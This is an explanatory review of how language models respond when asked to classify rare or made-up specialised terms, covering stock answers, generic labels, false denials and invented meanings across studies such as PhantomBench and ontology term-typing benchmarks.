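# Stock answers and "does not exist" replies when language models classify unfamiliar specialised terms

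## What can a language model reply when it is asked to classify a term it does not know?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns it picked up from a very large body of writing. Among many other uses, researchers have such models sort specialised vocabulary: someone supplies the name of a drug, a cell process or a landform, and the model returns the kind of thing the name stands for. The answers often go into an ontology, a structured list of a field's concepts with their categories and relations, and often an identifier for each concept. Ontologies get big. The Gene Ontology, which describes what the products of genes do, held 42,854 concepts when Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) tested language models on it in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*

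Many names in an ontology are rare. A term's familiarity is how well the model's training covered it, which researchers usually estimate by counting how often the term occurs in text. A model still has to produce some reply when a term is unfamiliar, and the possible replies differ in more ways than being right or wrong.

### A real term and a made-up one

Levamisole is a real drug against parasitic worms, and general text mentions it far less often than aspirin. "Levamisole dermatitis" is a pseudo-term, a made-up term that looks like a real one. It comes from *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen's (2026) test set of 62,411 invented terms and names. Their program took real terms, replaced half of the words with other words or with blends of two words, and discarded every result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. "Levamisole dermatitis" is a slightly imperfect example because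 both words are real and the combination is easy to interpret, so a doctor could start using it.

This table illustrates how a model might reply when a user asks what kind of thing each of the two terms refers to. The replies are not taken from any particular model.

| Type of reply | To "levamisole" (real) | To "levamisole dermatitis" (made up) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | "A drug" | None exists |
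| Generic label | "A disease", or "A chemical compound" | "A disease" |
| Denial of existence | "There is no such term" (false) | "There is no such term" (true) |
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know this term" | "I don't know this term" |
| Request for context | "Which field does it come from?" | "Where did you read this?" |
| Guess from the parts | "The ending suggests a drug" | "Perhaps a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" |
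| Silent substitution | "A treatment for Parkinson's disease" (that is levodopa) | "An itchy rash, common in children" (that is atopic dermatitis) |
| Invented answer | "A mineral from volcanic rock" | "A hereditary skin disease from northern Brazil" |

"There is no such term" is a false denial when the term is real, but the best possible reply when it is a pseudo-term. A model that has never encountered either term has little basis for telling them apart. "I don't know" is safe in both cases, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know the category of levamisole.

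Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", asking for context or denying that the term exists. Jung and Gonen use a broader definition that also includes openly guessing from the term's parts and suggesting that the user made a typing error.

Silent substitution is harder to classify, because the model answers about a different term without saying so. One of the pseudo-terms in *PhantomBench* is "deathinducing excitation", and a model may respond by explaining the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The explanation may be accurate, but Jung and Gonen point out that the user is likely to overlook the swap. A program that reads only the category will also count the levodopa reply in the table as correct, because levodopa and levamisole, the term the model was asked about, are both drugs.

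Real replies also mix these types. When asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened, the model Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then described a train derailment near Atlanta airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen give this reply as an example of an abstention followed by made-up content. Someone who reads only the first sentence will mistakenly classify the whole reply as a correct denial.

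The main concern here is fallback answers, which a model gives to many unfamiliar terms and which depend little or not at all on the term itself. A generic label is a fallback answer that names a broad or common category. A denial that the term exists can also be a fallback answer if the model gives it for every strange-looking name. If a model classifies "levamisole dermatitis" as "a disease", that may be a stock reply, or it may come from the word "dermatitis", which does point to a disease. We can only distinguish the two by looking at the model's replies to other terms.

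### Term typing

Term typing means assigning a specialised term to a general category. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2023) made it a task for language models in *LLMs4OL*, short for "large language models for ontology learning". They divide building an ontology into six steps: collecting texts, extracting terms, typing the terms, arranging the types in an "is-a" hierarchy, finding other relations between types, and finding the rules that constrain them. They tested models on term typing, on the hierarchy (is one type a kind of another?) and on the other relations. A public competition later adopted the scheme, and *LLMs4OL 2024 Overview* (2024) lists term-typing subtasks on WordNet, a database of English words, on GeoNames, a database of places, and on medical vocabularies.

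Formally, the task is to select, from a set of candidate types T = {t₁, t₂, …, t_N}, all the types that correctly describe a term L. *Supplementary Materials for “OntoLearner”* (2026), which documents a software library for these tasks, gives the example of "aspirin" with the candidates drug, chemical compound, disease and procedure. The correct output is both drug and chemical compound. In *When Does Bigger Help?*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026) instead ask for the single most appropriate type. The choice of definition matters for fallback answers, since "chemical compound" is correct for aspirin under the first but may be wrong under the second.

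Studies differ more in how they put the question to the model than in how they define the task. The 2023 template consisted of an optional sentence of context, the term, a few words naming the domain, and a blank for the model to fill. For WordNet, the words between the term and the blank might be "part of speech is a". The template didn't list the possible types, so the model had to supply a type itself. In *Automatic Ontology Term Typing by LLMs*, presented at a workshop in November 2024, Bhattacharya, de Boer and Sosnovsky gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a flat list of every concept label in the ontology and asked for a ranked selection. The list had 76 labels for an ontology of wines and 434 for one of digital evidence. The 2026 study, which tests 13 models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 series, adds a search step. A separate program finds the ontology entries most similar to the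 term, and the model receives those entries before it answers.

A model can give any reply in the table above to an open question. Answers chosen from a fixed list of labels are easy to score, but unless the list contains an entry such as "none of these", a model that follows the instructions cannot deny that the term exists, ask for context or admit ignorance. Without such an entry, any answer it gives for an unfamiliar term will look like a classification, which makes fallback answers hard to detect.

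The length of the list also varies widely. In the 2023 tests, WordNet had 4 types, GeoNames had 680, and the three medical vocabularies had between 87 and 125. GPT-4, then the newest model, ranked the right type first for 90.1% of WordNet terms and 16.1% of terms from the US National Cancer Institute's vocabulary, which has 125 types. These scores are dated, but they show that a long list was not the only obstacle, because GPT-4 did better on GeoNames than on the cancer vocabulary.

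*Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* (2024) tests whether context helps a model with a term it has never met, as it helps a human reader. The paper uses WordNet to create parallel texts, one in English and one with gibberish in place of the real terms, while keeping the relations between concepts the same. Off-the-shelf models did not reason consistently from these relations and relied on word meanings they had already learned. Fine-tuning improved the results, even for arbitrary terms absent from the original training.

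### Where an answer comes from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the notation q(a | h) for the probability of token a after the context h, where h contains the question and everything the model has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore has a probability distribution over all the replies it could produce, though a user sees only one of them.

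Training shapes this distribution in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and its distribution comes to resemble that text (*Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025). Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. When the scores come from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If those people tend to prefer a confident category to an "I don't know", training will favor the confident category, whether or not the model knows the term.

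The last step is to pick an answer from the distribution, and the person running the model controls how. Suppose the model gives "drug" a probability of 40%, "disease" 35% and "mineral" 25%, and each answer is one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the reply is "drug" every time. Random sampling returns the three answers in proportion to their probabilities. The program can change those probabilities by dividing the model's scores by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.5 changes them to about 46%, 36% and 18%. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

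Greedy decoding therefore hides the model's uncertainty. Our imaginary model gives three answers nearly equal probability, yet a user who asks ten times gets "drug" ten times. Bombieri and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models for the identifiers of Gene Ontology concepts. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 returned nearly the same identifier in all ten repetitions even for the group of concepts with the fewest mentions on the web, and none of its identifiers in that group was correct. As they raised the temperature, the answers for rare concepts began to vary, while those for common concepts mostly stayed the same.

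### Two kinds of diversity

That experiment measured variation within a term, which is how much a model's answer changes when someone asks about the same term repeatedly. Diversity across terms is how many different answers a model gives over a list of different terms. Four imaginary models illustrate how the two can differ. Each receives the list aspirin, asthma, appendectomy and levamisole twice, in that order. The correct answers are drug, disease, procedure and drug.

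| Model | First round | Second round | Diversity across terms | Variation within a term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | disease, disease, disease, disease | the same | one answer | none |
| Random | procedure, drug, disease, drug | disease, disease, drug, procedure | three answers | high |
| Knowledgeable | drug, disease, procedure, drug | the same | three answers | none |
| Mixed | drug, disease, procedure, disease | the same | three answers | none |

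Both measurements are needed, because the random model can match the knowledgeable one on diversity across terms, and the constant model can match it on variation within a term. Even together, they miss the mixed model, which is probably the realistic case. It classifies the three common terms correctly, falls back on "disease" for levamisole, and matches the knowledgeable model on both measurements. Detecting the fallback answer requires looking at the unfamiliar terms separately and having enough of them to see "disease" recur. The composition of the list also matters, because the constant model would score 100% if every term named a disease.

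Much of the research on repetitive model output concerns variation among answers to a single prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the effective number of different answers to one input fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after the later training stages. Skobelev and colleagues also measure repetition for a fixed prompt. With enough examples of the desired answers, fine-tuning brought four models close to the diversity of human survey respondents, which shows that collapse is not inevitable. These results do not carry over directly to a list of terms. The knowledgeable model in the table gives the same answer every time it is asked about a given term, and this consistency is desirable. Skobelev and colleagues also note earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity both within and across prompts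 in summarisation, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

The constant and random models share the defect of giving degenerate answers, which carry no information about the term. Formally, P(answer | term) = P(answer) for every term on the list, so someone who saw only the answers could match them to the terms no better than by chance. A degenerate answer can still be correct, as the constant model's is for asthma, and an invented answer can be specific to its term yet entirely false. Replying "I don't know" to every term is also degenerate. If the model gives that reply only for unfamiliar terms, the reply doesn't indicate their categories, but it shows the user which terms to look up.

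### What the confusion costs

A careful cataloguer who is unsure about levamisole might write "chemical compound", which is broad but true. A model with no information might write the same thing, as it would for a protein or a plant, and the database entry would not show the difference. Scoring rules can even reward the guess. Bhattacharya and colleagues assign each concept a relevance of 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps in the hierarchy between that concept and the correct one, so the correct concept scores 1, its parent ½ and its grandparent ⅓. This partial credit is sensible if the broader category reflects partial knowledge, but too generous if the model gives that category to every term.

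They also counted how often GPT-4o returned each concept. In the wine ontology, concepts with more subcategories came up more often, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.57 depending on the prompt. In the digital-evidence ontology, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.55. They call the study preliminary and suggest that broad concepts may be easier for a model to retrieve. The correlations cannot distinguish this explanation from a habit of falling back on broad labels.

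A program can check whether an identifier exists, but this check would have caught only a minority of GPT-4's wrong answers in tests by Bombieri and colleagues. On the Gene Ontology, 7.6% of the wrong answers were identifiers that do not exist, and the rest were real identifiers of other concepts. On ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, 30.2% of the wrong answers were nonexistent identifiers.

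A false denial causes harm by omission, which makes it harder to detect than a wrong identifier. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) covers the matching of medical terms to OMOP, a standard vocabulary for patient records, and distinguishes three failures: no match found, an identifier that does not exist, and an identifier that belongs to a different name. Looking up the identifier reveals the second failure and comparing names reveals the third, but a "no match found" reply provides no identifier to check. If the next program drops unmatched terms, a false denial removes a real concept from the data without showing an error in the finished table.

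A model is probably most likely to deny that a term exists when the concept is rare. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025), LLaMa 3.1 405B gave wrong identifiers most often for Gene Ontology terms that curators had never used to annotate a protein. These errors were not denials, but if denials are also more common for less familiar terms, they will mostly affect concepts with few other records that could alert a curator to the loss.

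## How often do models give the same few answers to many different terms?

When Bombieri and colleagues asked a language model for the identifiers of 15,543 anatomical terms, it gave only 30 different answers. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tested, gave 2,971. Each term has its own identifier, so correct answers would never repeat. Repetition is harder to measure when models assign categories, because many terms can correctly share one.

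### Counting identifiers

The anatomical terms come from Uberon, an anatomy ontology covering many species. The study also used the Gene Ontology, 11,494 of the less specific codes in ICD-10, and 30,000 concepts from Wikidata, a general knowledge base. The models were Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI; Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash; and the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

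The prompt for the three chat models named the ontology, gave the term, and told the model to write only the identifier. Pythia, which completes text, received a sentence that stopped just before the identifier. The researchers first tried several wordings on 100 concepts, saw little difference, and kept the shortest. They set the temperature to 0 and used a program to extract the identifier from each reply. The prompt didn't offer "I don't know" as an option, and the published tables don't include a count of refusals.

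This table gives the number of different identifiers in each model's answers. The number in brackets is the average number of terms per identifier, which would be 1 for a perfect model.

| Resource | Terms | Pythia-12B | Gemini-1.5-Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberon | 15,543 | 30 (518) | 237 (66) | 641 (24) | 2,971 (5.2) |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 1,353 (32) | 5,558 (7.7) | 7,182 (6.0) | 12,308 (3.5) |
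| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 1,002 (11) | 3,288 (3.5) | 5,593 (2.1) | 6,633 (1.7) |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 125 (240) | 8,817 (3.4) | 7,734 (3.9) | 15,539 (1.9) |

More accurate models mostly repeated answers less. On Wikidata, however, Gemini gave more distinct answers than GPT-3.5, although only about 0.01% of Gemini's answers were correct. GPT-4 was right for 37.5% of the ICD-10 terms, 12.7% of the Gene Ontology, 1.3% of Uberon and 0.7% of Wikidata. The figures for GPT-3.5, in the same order, were 24.9%, 6.1%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Gemini was right for 6.5% of the ICD-10 terms and 1.4% of the Gene Ontology. Pythia was right for less than 1% of the terms from every source, and for none from Uberon.

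Some repetition would happen even by chance. A program that picked one of the 15,543 Uberon identifiers at random for each term would pick some several times and miss others, using on average about 63% of them (1 − 1/e), or roughly 9,800. GPT-4 used less than a third as many. On the Gene Ontology, random picking would produce about 27,100 different identifiers, more than twice GPT-4's number. GPT-4 therefore repeated itself considerably more than a random picker would, even though its answers were by far the most varied of the four models.

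The averages also make the better models' errors look more varied than they are, because correct answers are all different. On ICD-10, GPT-4 gave about 4,300 correct answers. Its roughly 7,200 wrong answers added only about 2,300 more distinct identifiers.

A count of different answers doesn't show how evenly a model uses them. GPT-4's 2,971 Uberon identifiers could each cover about five terms, which might be ordinary confusion between similar body parts. Or one identifier could cover 12,573 terms and the others one term each, which would be a stock answer. Greedy decoding may also exaggerate how often answers repeat, because it leaves out a model's less probable answers.

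### Which identifiers come back?

Most of the repeated answers on Uberon were real identifiers attached to the wrong terms. Nine of the 30 different identifiers Pythia gave do not exist, and they made up 12.1% of its answers. It gave each of the 21 real ones for about 650 terms on average. About a third of GPT-4's different Uberon identifiers were invented, but they made up only 15.9% of its wrong answers. From these shares, we calculate that GPT-4 gave each invented identifier for about 2.5 terms on average and each real one for about 6.6.

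Invented codes accounted for up to 53.6% of errors on ICD-10 (Pythia), but at most 11.8% on the Gene Ontology (Gemini).

Bombieri and colleagues suspected that models fall back on the identifiers of well-known concepts. To test this, they counted the web documents that contain both a concept's name and its identifier, and sorted the concepts into 50 groups from rarest to most common. For each model, they then took the 500 identifiers that it repeated most and calculated for each group

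R = n / (500 × N_group / N),

where n is how many of the 500 belong to the group, N_group is the number of concepts in the group, and N is the number of concepts overall. If a group contains 2% of all concepts, we would expect it to contain 10 of the 500 repeated identifiers. If it contains 40, R is 4.

On the Gene Ontology, R rose with popularity for three of the models. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if R rose at every step, was 0.87 for both Pythia and Gemini and 0.95 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 showed no correlation, and its repeated identifiers were spread more evenly over rare and common concepts. On ICD-10, the pattern held for Pythia (0.90) and Gemini (0.83) but not for either OpenAI model. Popularity therefore predicts the stock answers of the weaker models fairly well, but something else must explain GPT-4's. The researchers left out Uberon and Wikidata because the models did so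 badly on them, so nobody has tested this explanation on the 30 identifiers.

They also compared the name of the correct concept with the name belonging to the identifier the model gave, which helps to separate stock answers from near misses. The score is the number of words the two names share divided by the total number of distinct words in them. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words, so they score 0.5. GPT-4's wrong answers averaged 0.34 on the Gene Ontology, which suggests that it often confused a concept with one of its neighbours. Gene Ontology names have many words in common anyway, though, and even Pythia averaged 0.15.

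If several neighbouring terms receive the same wrong identifier, the number of different answers falls, but the answers still depend on the terms, so I would not call them fallback answers. On Uberon, GPT-4's average was 0.03 and Pythia's was 0.001, so their repeated answers had almost nothing to do with the wording of the question.

### Stock codes and vague codes in medical billing

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the codes that American hospitals use for billing. They collected every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. There were 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM and 15,950 from ICD-10-CM, an older and a newer American version of the disease classification, and 3,673 from CPT, a list of medical procedures. In December 2023 they gave four models the official description of each code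 and asked for the code, at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4 did best, with 45.9% correct on ICD-9-CM, 33.9% on ICD-10-CM and 49.8% on CPT.

The next table shows the results for ICD-10-CM. The last three columns cover wrong answers only.

| Model | Correct | Code does not exist | Code too vague for billing | Mean repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.2% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 93.6 |
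| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 37.4% | 12.6% | 46.2 |
| Llama2-70b Chat | 1.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% | 63.1 |

GPT-3.5 repeated answers the most, although it was the second most accurate model. Its mean on ICD-9-CM was only 4.9, so a model can repeat answers much more with one vocabulary than with another.

The paper doesn't make clear how it calculated the mean, so dividing the number of wrong answers by the mean may not give the number of different codes. If one code appears 91 times among 100 wrong answers and nine others appear once each, the mean frequency is 10 when averaged over the ten codes but about 83 when averaged over the 100 answers. A few very frequent codes could therefore produce a figure like 93.6 even if the model also gave many other codes.

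For nearly all the models, the most repeated CPT code was 84120, a laboratory test that measures porphyrins, a group of chemicals, in urine. The test is narrow and fairly obscure, so a stock answer doesn't have to be a broad or common category. Soroush and colleagues looked for a pattern in the repeated codes and found none. They suggest that the models may be biased towards particular codes or that the training data may have gaps.

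Vague codes are closer to the generic label "a disease". An ICD code is too vague for billing if it names a group of conditions when the insurer requires a specific one. Such codes made up between 6.4% and 19.1% of the wrong answers on ICD-9-CM. The highest share overall was 35.1%, for Llama2 on ICD-10-CM.

A broader code can also be a true answer. Two physicians rated the wrong codes in a sample of 200 from each list, weighted towards codes the hospitals used often. They judged 29.9% of GPT-3.5's wrong ICD-9-CM codes to be correct but too general, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4 and 1.6% for Llama2. The counts are small (29.9% is 20 of 67 codes) and the physicians agreed only moderately. Still, the ratings suggest that many of GPT-3.5's broad answers reflected partial knowledge, while Llama2's rarely did.

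GPT-4 did much better on common codes, getting 75.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes right in this sample, compared with 33.9% on the full list. In Abdelgadir, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), *AI integration in nephrology*, ChatGPT 4.0 correctly coded 99 of 100 simulated cases of mostly common kidney conditions. In both rounds of the test, its only error was on Bartter syndrome, a rare disease. ChatGPT was also given a description of the patient and asked for the most suitable code, so the tests differed in more than how familiar the conditions were. Mount Sinai cautioned in its press release about the billing study that models might do worse in real use than on the artificial task of matching codes to descriptions.

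### Categories that are too broad

Over-broad answers are also the main type of error for a model built to name categories. In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on pairs of concepts from WordNet. Given a word and its definition, the model must name the broader concept directly above it, such as "big cat" for "tiger".

To classify the model's errors, the researchers examined about 200 examples by hand and asked ChatGPT to propose error types. They merged the results into five types and had ChatGPT sort the wrong answers into them. One type, "Overly Broad Predictions", accounted for 75% of cases. The researchers blame the model's training on WordNet, which is less detailed than the music and medical vocabularies in the tests.

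This is the closest of these results to term typing, but it doesn't show that the model gave the same broad answer to many terms. The error analysis uses one type for all answers that are too broad, whether they depend on the term ("feline" for "tiger") or could be given for almost anything ("entity"). It doesn't count how often each answer recurs, and it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of what is too broad.

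### A nearly constant answer to gibberish

*Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* provides indirect evidence from an experiment that replaced words with gibberish. It covered WordNet concepts related to sweets, football and musical instruments. For example, "macaron" became "twiglomptoroa", and the definitions changed to match. Each question gave the model two concepts with their definitions and asked whether the first was a kind of the second, so there were only two possible answers. The definitions often contain enough information to answer without knowing the words.

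The paper reports recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of a class that the model finds, and precision is the share of its answers for that class that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The paper calculates each score separately for "yes" and "no", then averages the two to get the macro average.

Suppose that half of the pairs are true and a model always answers "no":

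| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| Macro average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

A model that always answers "yes" gets the same averages, whereas one that answers at random gets about 0.5 for all three. GPT-3.5 had a macro recall of 0.505 and a macro F1 of 0.333 on the gibberish football terms, compared with 0.701 and 0.648 on the real English terms.

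The match suggests that GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer to every gibberish pair. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how many times the model answered "yes" or "no". The answers cannot all have been the same, because that would give a macro precision of 0.25, and the reported figure was 0.640. A few exceptions would explain the difference. If a model was given 1,000 true and 1,000 false pairs and answered "yes" to only 14 true ones and 4 false ones, its macro recall would be 0.505, its macro precision 0.640 and its macro F1 about 0.35.

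The inference also depends on the balance between true and false pairs, which the paper doesn't state for this test. It says only that the authors created one or two false pairs for each true one. If a constant answer is correct for a share p of the pairs, macro recall is still 0.5, but macro F1 is p/(1 + p). With two false pairs for each true one, always answering "no" would give 0.4 and always answering "yes" would give 0.25. The observed 0.333 best fits roughly equal numbers of true and false pairs.

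Falcon-40B failed on the same football terms in a different way. Its recall of 0.475 and F1 of 0.478 look more like guessing than a fixed answer. GPT-4, which the authors tested only on sweets to save money, fell from an F1 of 0.945 in English to 0.566 in gibberish, with a recall of 0.576. It did only a little better than chance in gibberish, though it was not giving a constant answer.

We can check the calculation properly for a smaller model, Falcon-7B, because the paper gives the proportion of true and false pairs in its fine-tuning experiment. Always answering "false" would produce an F1 of 0.356 on sweets, 0.305 on football and 0.300 on music. Before fine-tuning, Falcon-7B scored 0.352, 0.309 and 0.300 on the gibberish versions. It did nearly as badly on the real English terms, scoring 0.388, 0.325 and 0.327. Its near-constant answer therefore had little to do with unfamiliar words,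 and the model probably couldn't do the task. GPT-3.5 is a better example of a fallback answer because it could do the task in English.

### Newer models

The journal version of Bombieri and colleagues' study is dated December 2026, but its newest models are from 2023 and 2024. A limited search of preprints found no count of how many different answers later models give, and no term-typing study that counts both different answers and replies that a term does not exist. How often current models repeat answers for unfamiliar terms is therefore an open question, and the ratio of 518 terms per identifier may not hold for them.

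If every term has its own identifier, a model must give at least as many different answers as correct ones, so its accuracy sets a lower limit on the number of different answers. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025), GPT-4o was right for 8.8% of 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, so it must have given at least 1,670 or so different identifiers. The accuracy figure doesn't show how often the other 17,300 or so answers repeated.

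A model's accuracy limits how often it can be repeating the same wrong answers, and this limit is more informative for gene symbols. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025, *From Memorization to Generalization*) asked GPT-4o for the symbols of nearly 4,000 human proteins. It got 95.3% right, so it cannot have given the same few answers for a large share of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 73.7% right. Unlike Gene Ontology numbers, gene symbols resemble the names they stand for, as in TP53 for "tumor protein p53", and they appear far more often in the scientific literature. A model that repeats itself on one kind of identifier may therefore do well on another.

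In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to term typing. They took the people, organisations and things mentioned in a set of sentences, divided them into four groups by number of Google results, and asked models for their types. A later version of the paper includes Llama 3 and Qwen3. Qwen3 did worse on rare names at every size tested, but the scores don't measure whether those names received the same few types. Many of the rarest names are also long phrases, such as "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", rather than technical terms.

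In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), models sorted descriptions of attacks by type, and one of the available labels was "Unknown". Without training examples, Claude Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had F1 scores of only 0.03 to 0.09 on that label, although Gemini reached 0.95 on bombings. Two smaller models trained on human-labelled examples scored 0.61 and 0.65 on "Unknown". The large models may have rarely chosen the label or chosen it for the wrong events, but in either case they did not use it as the human coders had.

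## When does a model say that a term does not exist, and when does it invent a meaning?

Most of the studies of repeated answers gave models little room to deny that a term exists. When the question is open-ended, whether they deny it depends heavily on the wording. Jung and Gonen asked six small, popular open models about the made-up terms and names in *PhantomBench*. The models replied as if the thing existed in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means.

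A request to classify a term resembles the second question, because it assumes that there is something to classify. *PhantomBench* contains no term-typing questions, so this comparison rests only on their wording.

### Making up terms and checking that they are new

Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real terms and names. Of the finished items, 36,901 are terms. More than three quarters of these derive from one collection of medical expressions, and the rest from disease names, drug names and similar medical vocabulary, science glossaries, and English legal terms. The remaining 25,510 items are names of supposed festivals, elections, accidents and other specific things.

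To blend two words, their program cuts them where it finds a common beginning or ending, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". Replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the blend gives "entermolecule chemistry". For names, the program attaches a rarer phrase to a frequent pattern. For example, it combines "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" into something that could pass for a conference title.

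The program produced 109,573 candidate names. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma v1.7, a text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. They discarded the 31,001 names (28.3%) that appeared there, including 3,402 that appeared exactly once. They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern, which left 62,411.

Some of the terms may be real, since a term can exist without appearing in Dolma. In a sample of 2,260 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. A separate check found that 156 items (6.9%) had a variant in Dolma, such as a different spelling, although some of those variants meant something else. Removing either group changed no model's hallucination rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

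Two fluent English speakers, neither of them a specialist, also rated a sample of the terms for plausibility. They gave the made-up terms an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the rare real terms 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the made-up terms look real to people, because the raters' individual scores barely agreed.

### Questions and scoring

Every item in the benchmark comes with questions about its existence, meaning, date and place. "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" leaves open whether X exists, whereas "Where was 'X' discovered?" is worded as if it does. Some terms also come with questions about their word origin, applications and relation to other concepts.

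A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads each reply and decides whether it abstains, in the benchmark's broad sense of the word. Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 replies and found that the judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is

HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[reply i does not abstain],

where N is the number of replies and the bracket counts 1 for each reply that doesn't abstain and 0 for the rest.

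The formula makes scoring simple because any information about a thing that doesn't exist must be unfounded, so nobody has to check it. But a model that replies "there is no such term" to everything gets a perfect score of 0, so the rate needs to be reported with a figure for real terms.

### Which models invent meanings?

The next table covers 1,060 of the pseudo-terms, mostly medical and scientific. It gives the share of replies that did not abstain.

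| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Among the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the whole benchmark, hallucination rates across the four basic questions ranged from 7.3% of replies for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 accepted nearly half of the items even when asked whether they exist. It raises the group's averages, but wording also affects the other five models, which hallucinated in about 10% of replies when asked whether an item exists and 23% when asked what it means.

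Google's proprietary Gemini models show a wider gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated 3% of the pseudo-terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained ten times as many when asked what they meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, did no better on either question. Such a model apparently has information that casts doubt on the term but doesn't use it unless the user asks whether the term exists. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, though, because "does this actually exist?" hints that the answer is no.

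Questions about dates and places produced fewer inventions than questions about meaning, at 22% and 29% on average for the six models. Jung and Gonen suggest that a narrow range of possible answers makes inventing harder. Questions about word origins, applications and related concepts, which are open-ended, again produced more inventions.

How a pseudo-term is formed also matters. Those derived from disease names mostly combine real words, as in "hemophilia lymphoma". A smaller set contains many single coinages that resemble drug names, such as "Clutterine". On the meaning question, the six models' average hallucination rate was 47% for the first group and 22% for the second, and all six had a higher rate for the first. Like "levamisole dermatitis", "hemophilia lymphoma" is easy to interpret. If a model presents its interpretation as an established definition, the judge counts it as a hallucination,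 but if the model labels it as a guess, the judge counts it as an abstention. Some of the measured hallucinations are therefore overconfident interpretations rather than minerals or tropical diseases made up from nothing.

Jung and Gonen also measured how well several properties of an item predict hallucination. Models hallucinated more about items that closely resemble the real term they came from, but the rank correlation was only 0.21.

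### Reasoning, size and specialisation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Jung and Gonen place two models in this category, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B. They rarely went wrong when asked whether a term exists, but they explained more than half of the pseudo-terms when asked what the terms mean. For GPT-OSS, this share fell from 55% to 41% when Jung and Gonen raised the reasoning level from low to medium.

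That comparison is incomplete because at the medium reasoning level the model ran out of space before answering about a fifth of the questions, and the published rate leaves those out. Even if every missing answer had been a hallucination, the medium rate would be 0.80 × 41% + 20%, or roughly 53%, which is still no higher than the rate at the low level. The same calculation is inconclusive for dates and places, where the model left half or more of the questions unfinished, so the effect of reasoning on those remains unknown.

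Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate on the meaning question fell from 23% for the smallest model to 8% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 14% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama's rate nearly doubled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions.

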